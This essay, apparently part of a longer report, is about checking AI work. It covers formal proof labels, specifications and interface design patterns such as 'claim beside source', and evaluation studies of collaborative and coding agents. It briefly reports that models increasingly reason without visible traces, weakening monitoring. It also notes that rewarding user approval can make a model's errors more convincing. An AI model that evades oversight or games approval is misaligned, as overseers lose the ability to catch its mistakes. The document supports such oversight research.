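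A label such as "checked in Lean" can also mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw a paper and a successful check side by side could easily assume that Lean had checked the main theorem. An interface could prevent this by showing which theorem in the paper Lean had checked, next to its formal statement.

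### When nobody can write down the goal

Software has the same problem more often, because a program rarely has a short, agreed statement of what it should do. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a formal proof that the output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so the developer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. Sorting is simple enough that people have worked out both conditions. But if someone forgets to include refunds in the requirements for a gym's billing system, a proof that the program meets those requirements won't show that it handles refunds correctly.

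People also discover some of their requirements only by looking at results, as the developers who revised their criteria while grading AI outputs did, so even a careful specification written in advance will be incomplete. Formal checking is still useful for the requirements people can state, such as "the system never charges a member twice for the same class". The checker verifies the code against those requirements, so reviewers can concentrate on whether the list of requirements, which is often shorter than the program, is right and complete.

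People may not agree on the goal of a policy. If a city asked an AI for a rule for allocating social housing, a program could prove that the rule places every applicant in the queue and never ranks two identical applications differently. It could not prove that need should count for more than waiting time, which is for the city to decide. It also could not prove that the rule will shorten the queue, because that depends on how landlords and tenants respond. The city could try the rule in one district, but this would provide evidence rather than proof, and only after some people had waited longer than others.

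Most scientific research lies between these cases. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the ways of checking what AI research systems produce. Formal proof checkers come first, followed by tests that a computer can run and physical experiments. Human judgement and the opinions of other models are near the bottom. Of the 24 working systems examined, 83 percent had public code, but only 38 percent had public records or settings needed to reproduce a run. Developers could make many of these results easier to check by publishing more, without any advance in AI.

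### Reading the reasoning instead

Where no program can check an answer, people can try reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. An adviser in the housing example could look for the point where the model gave waiting time more weight than need. This method is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that these models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

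This doesn't affect whether the Riemann proof is correct, because the kernel checks only the finished proof and not the thoughts that led to it. But for the housing rule, it removes one of the few things an adviser could inspect, and text translations of the model's internal activity are not yet reliable enough to replace it. The city could ask for a separate justification that lists the assumptions, the evidence for each and the calculations, so advisers could check them one by one. Training a model to write such justifications well would be harder than training Kim and Lee's translator, because someone would first have to decide which housing rules count as correct answers.

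## How can interface designers and AI researchers design these systems together?

An interface can list an agent's assumptions only if the agent reports them, and it can explain an update only if the developer knows what changed. In their 2019 proposal, Amershi, Kamar and Kıcıman asked both interface designers and AI researchers to develop patterns for verifiability, control and consistency.

A *design pattern* describes a recurring problem and a reusable solution. The idea comes from the architect Christopher Alexander and later spread to software. In *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare*, Sheng, Shi and colleagues (2025) say that a pattern typically has a name, a problem, a solution and consequences, including its drawbacks. These parts make it more concrete than a guideline such as "support efficient correction".

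The pattern below is for checking an agent's claim against its source. It is partly based on HANSEL, the display that reopens the web pages behind an agent's answer. In the example, a teacher's agent reports the price of aquarium tickets.

| Part | Claim beside source |
|---|---|
| Problem | The teacher can't tell whether the price is right without searching a long record of the agent's work. |
| Solution | Software reopens the aquarium's price page with the agent's settings and shows it next to the claim, with the relevant line highlighted. A list of the agent's assumptions appears below. If no page supports the claim, the space stays empty. |
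| When to use it | One source can settle the claim, and the user knows enough to understand that source. |
| When to avoid it | The claim depends on a complete search, such as "this is the cheapest aquarium in the region". |
| Costs | The user spends time reading, may overlook text outside the highlight, and may feel surer without catching more errors. |
| What the model must do | Link each claim to a page, and report what it has assumed. |

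The display depends on the last row, even though it is not one of the usual parts of a pattern. If the agent left out its assumption about where the children live, the teacher would still buy the wrong tickets.

### How researchers have tested patterns and guidelines

In *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) condensed 168 recommendations from research and industry into 18 guidelines, such as "notify users about changes". Eleven of the researchers tested a draft on 13 products and features. Then 49 practitioners, recruited through a large software company, examined 20 popular products and recorded 313 cases where a product followed a guideline and 277 where it broke one. Products often failed to explain why they had done something. One participant found it hard to judge "update and adapt cautiously" in a single session, which suggests that a short inspection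 is a poor test of consistency.

Participants also rated how clear the guidelines were, and 11 other experts compared reworded versions with the originals. The study shows that practitioners can understand the guidelines and recognise them in common products. It did not test whether users are more likely to notice a wrong answer when a product follows the guidelines. Microsoft's *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction*, a website based on the paper, now links each guideline to design patterns and examples.

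Coactive design is an older method for designing systems in which people and robots work together. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) names three things the partners need from each other. *Observability* means each can see the relevant parts of the other's state and knowledge, *predictability* means each can rely on what the other will do, and *directability* means each can influence the other's behaviour. These roughly match verifiability, consistency and control, but they apply in both directions, so a car, for example, also needs to observe its driver. Designers rate how well each partner could do each step of a task alone and how much the other could help, then use the ratings to find where the interface needs a display or a control.

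Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition in which people remotely operated a simulated robot. One task was to pick up a hose and attach it to a tap. The team first recorded a successful grasp as a script and replayed it, but this often failed because the robot could not detect whether it had grasped the hose and the operator had no chance to check. The team then let the operator step through the script, see each action in advance, and change, repeat or skip it. In the competition, half of the 50 scripts ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the operator recovered from all of them. The team also kept a manual control for single joints, which made up about 1 percent of arm commands. Without it, they would have failed three of their five attempts at the hose task.

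The team placed first of 26, with 52 points to the runner-up's 39. Other teams had different software and operators, so we can't attribute the win to the method alone. But the competition tested whether an operator could notice real failures and recover from them.

*Unpacking Human-AI interactions* (Tsiakas and Murray-Rust, 2024) breaks interaction into units called *primitives*. In each one, a person or a model provides or requests a particular type of information, and designers combine these messages into patterns. In the aquarium example, the agent might provide a price and the teacher might request its source. The agent might then provide the page, and the teacher might provide a correction. Writing out these messages shows AI researchers what the model must be able to send and receive. Tsiakas and Murray-Rust built their vocabulary from published work and showed that it can describe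 existing systems, but this doesn't show that using it leads to better ones.

Sheng and colleagues screened 2,168 papers on AI in healthcare, selected 43 that justified their interface designs, and drew 12 patterns from them. They then interviewed 12 health professionals about when each pattern would help. One pattern, "Delayed Prediction", hides the AI's answer until the clinician has entered their own. Nine of the professionals thought it might be especially useful for novices. Three said that in an emergency such as sepsis, a high-risk prediction should appear at once.

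In workshops, 14 designers used the patterns to sketch interfaces for medical problems they had worked on. All of them valued having concrete solutions. Seven used the patterns to simplify a crowded design, and five used them to look for needs they had missed. But the workshops produced only sketches, which no clinician used to diagnose a patient.

"Hiding Explanations by Default", a pattern that designers like, could even make errors harder to catch. It shows the AI's reasons only on request, typically when the clinician disagrees with its answer. This saves time, but if the clinician and the AI make the same mistake, they agree, and the clinician has no prompt to look further.

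### What the interface needs from the model

Amershi and colleagues left out some principles because they depend on how developers build the model. One was that a system should be especially cautious when someone first starts using it. Several of the remedies for missed errors have the same limitation:

| What the user needs | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| A list of assumptions | Recognise what it has assumed and report it |
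| A question before a costly mistake | Notice that information is missing, without asking about everything |
| A plan they can edit | Act on the edits, even if the plan is only a simplified surrogate for its own process |
| An update that keeps what worked | Avoid new errors, for instance through a penalty during training |
| A solution they can follow | Write legibly, which may also take training |

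Designers can prototype these displays with invented assumptions or questions, but this won't show whether a real model can supply good ones. AI researchers, meanwhile, can train a model to report its assumptions without knowing whether anyone will read them.

### Training a model on whole conversations

Developers usually train a model on ratings of single replies, which favours an immediate answer over a question. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for what happens later in the conversation:

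1. The model writes a reply to a request.
2. A second language model plays the user, with a goal that the first model can't see, and the two continue for a few turns.
3. Software scores the whole conversation as *task success − min(λ × length, 1) + engagement*. The length is the amount of text the user has to read and write, λ sets how heavily it counts, and another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1.
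4. The reward for the reply is the average score over possible continuations.

A question that takes one turn but prevents a wrong draft can therefore receive a higher reward than an immediate answer. In tests with simulated users, a small model solved 11.0 percent of hard maths problems before training and 16.5 percent after. Instructing the untrained model to ask questions raised its score only to 12.5 percent, and it sometimes asked unnecessary ones. In a study with 201 crowd workers who wrote documents with an AI's help, the trained model increased their satisfaction by 17.6 percent and reduced the time they spent by 10.4 percent.

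How well this kind of training works depends on how realistic the simulated user is. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained one assistant with a language model told to play a user, and another with a model that had learned from real users' messages. In a study with 283 people, the first assistant won 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained version, which is no real improvement, while the second won 58 percent. Models told to play users tend to be too cooperative and to write unusually clear messages.

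Wu and colleagues also used a role-playing model, yet their assistant did help people. The two studies used different models, rewards and tasks, so they don't directly contradict each other. But good results with a simulated user are not enough to show that people will benefit. This also applies to *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), in which removing simulated conversations from training lowered a model's average score from 34.0 to 28.2, mostly because it did worse on a multi-turn coding test.

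Models can also learn to ask too many questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training a model on tasks in which it had to ask a simulated user for missing information. The model then began to ask needless questions in other conversations. The developers reduced the problem by adding penalties for unnecessary follow-up questions and for asking instead of answering. Such penalties could also discourage necessary questions, so developers should test whether the model asks needless questions and whether it fails to ask necessary ones.

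An assistant can learn to ask better questions without becoming slower. In a human study in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), an assistant trained to ask clarifying questions produced results closer to the target than the untrained version did. It also asked fewer yes-or-no questions and, after adjusting for the number of questions, generated about 1,400 fewer tokens per round.

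Wu and colleagues measured satisfaction and time, and Suh and colleagues measured which assistant people preferred. Neither study shows whether people caught more errors, and the training reward could lead them to catch fewer. Wu and colleagues penalise long conversations, and *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) penalises the number of turns and the length of messages. Listing evidence and assumptions makes a reply longer, so a model trained this way may leave them out unless they improve the result. For supervised work, the reward should also fall when the user accepts a wrong result. Developers would need to calculate this penalty from known answers, because rewarding users' approval can make errors more convincing.

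### Are people missing from research on coding agents?

Wang, Yang and colleagues argued in *Position* (August 2026) that research on coding agents concentrates too much on what agents can do alone. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which an agent succeeds if its code passes tests, and compared each successful solution with the one a human programmer had written.

For every model, more than 15 percent of the successful solutions were over one and a half times as long as the human version, which makes them slower to review. Newer models tended to write longer solutions. Two language models then compared what the code did with what the human version did. Both found at least one difference in 57 percent of the successful solutions, and the share was above half for every model. About 20 percent failed to do something that the human version did.

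Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these differences are not necessarily errors, because the problem descriptions often leave room for choice. The figure may also be too high. The researchers removed all newly created files before the comparison, so any part of a solution that an agent had put in a new file would appear to be missing. The two judges may also have made the same mistakes. Even so, the results suggest that the tests often leave open decisions about the program's behaviour that a user might want to know about.

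Wang and colleagues propose that agents present their work for review in a form that suits the task. For a program that processes data, the agent could summarise the main steps, including how it handled missing values. For a web page, it could show the page so that people can judge the design at a glance. These suggestions are sensible, but nobody has shown that they help people catch more errors. The agent's summary can be wrong, and a preview won't reveal that a form sends data to the wrong address.

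### What automated checks and people can each catch

One objection to this focus on people is that human review costs too much and can't keep up with the work agents produce. The experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code supports this objection, since an automatic classifier caught far more of them than human testers did. Wang and colleagues reply that researchers can reduce the cost with simulated users and automatic measures of code readability. But simulated users can mislead, as Suh and colleagues found, and readable code can still be wrong.

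| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Failures on the cases they cover, every time they run | Requirements that nobody tested |
| A formal proof checker | Any invalid step, however long the proof | A theorem that is not the one people wanted |
| An AI reviewer | Known kinds of dangerous action or false report, in large numbers | Mistakes it shares with the agent, and facts that neither has |
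| A person | A misunderstood goal, a missing local fact or an unacceptable compromise | Rare errors, errors buried in long outputs, and errors outside their expertise |

The objection is right about volume, and developers should automate any check that software can do reliably. But someone has to decide what the software should check. Wang and colleagues point out that if the same AI writes both a program and its tests, users also have to check whether the tests capture their intentions. People's time is better spent on goals, assumptions and results that no test covers than on repeating a machine's checks.

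### How to test whether a pattern works

A useful evaluation would measure the errors that get past people. For the "claim beside source" pattern, it could run as follows:

1. Experts establish the right answers to a set of tasks. Most of the wrong reports come from real agents, and the researchers plant further errors of kinds that would otherwise be too rare, such as an unstated assumption.
2. People who do this kind of work review the reports, with as much time as they would have in their jobs. Most of the reports are correct, as they would be in practice.
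3. Half of the reviewers, chosen at random, see the agent's ordinary report, and the others see the new display. An automated check also runs on every report, to show which errors only people catch.
4. Reviewers accept or reject each report, rate their confidence and say what is wrong. A rejection counts as a detection only if they name the actual error.

Researchers should report detections and false alarms separately. Wang and colleagues suggest accuracy as one measure of how well people verify an agent's work, but accuracy can mislead when errors are rare. Suppose four of 40 reports are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything is 90 percent accurate but catches none of the errors. A reviewer who catches three of the errors but also rejects four correct reports is only 87.5 percent accurate, despite a detection rate of 75 percent and a false alarm rate of 11 percent. Researchers should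 also compare how long people took and how confident they were on the errors they caught and the errors they missed, because some displays have made people more confident without helping them find more errors.

Such a study needs many more wrong reports than most experiments have used. With 24 wrong reports per display, as in the last Magentic-UI study, and about half of them caught, the difference between two displays' detection rates has a margin of error of about 28 percentage points. With 200 per display, the margin falls to about 10 points, or somewhat more because judgements by the same person are not independent. If one report in ten is wrong and each report takes three minutes to review, 100 reviewers would need two hours each. If half were wrong, they would need only 24 minutes each, but they would also expect errors. A company could reduce the extra reviewing time by mixing test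 cases into ordinary work, provided that software removes them before anyone acts on them.

Each missed error also shows who needs to act. If the agent never reported its assumption, the AI researchers have to improve the model. If the assumption was on the screen and the reviewer didn't notice it, the designers have to change the display. If the reviewer noticed it but didn't realise it was wrong, they may need training, or someone with more expertise should do the review.

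The researchers should then update the model and repeat the test with two groups, one that has worked with the old version and one that has practised for just as long with the new one. Both would review new tasks that include negative flips. If the first group misses more of these, the difference measures how much the update harms existing users' ability to catch errors. The developers could then compare a note explaining the changes, a short practice session and a version trained to make fewer new errors to see which reduces that difference most.
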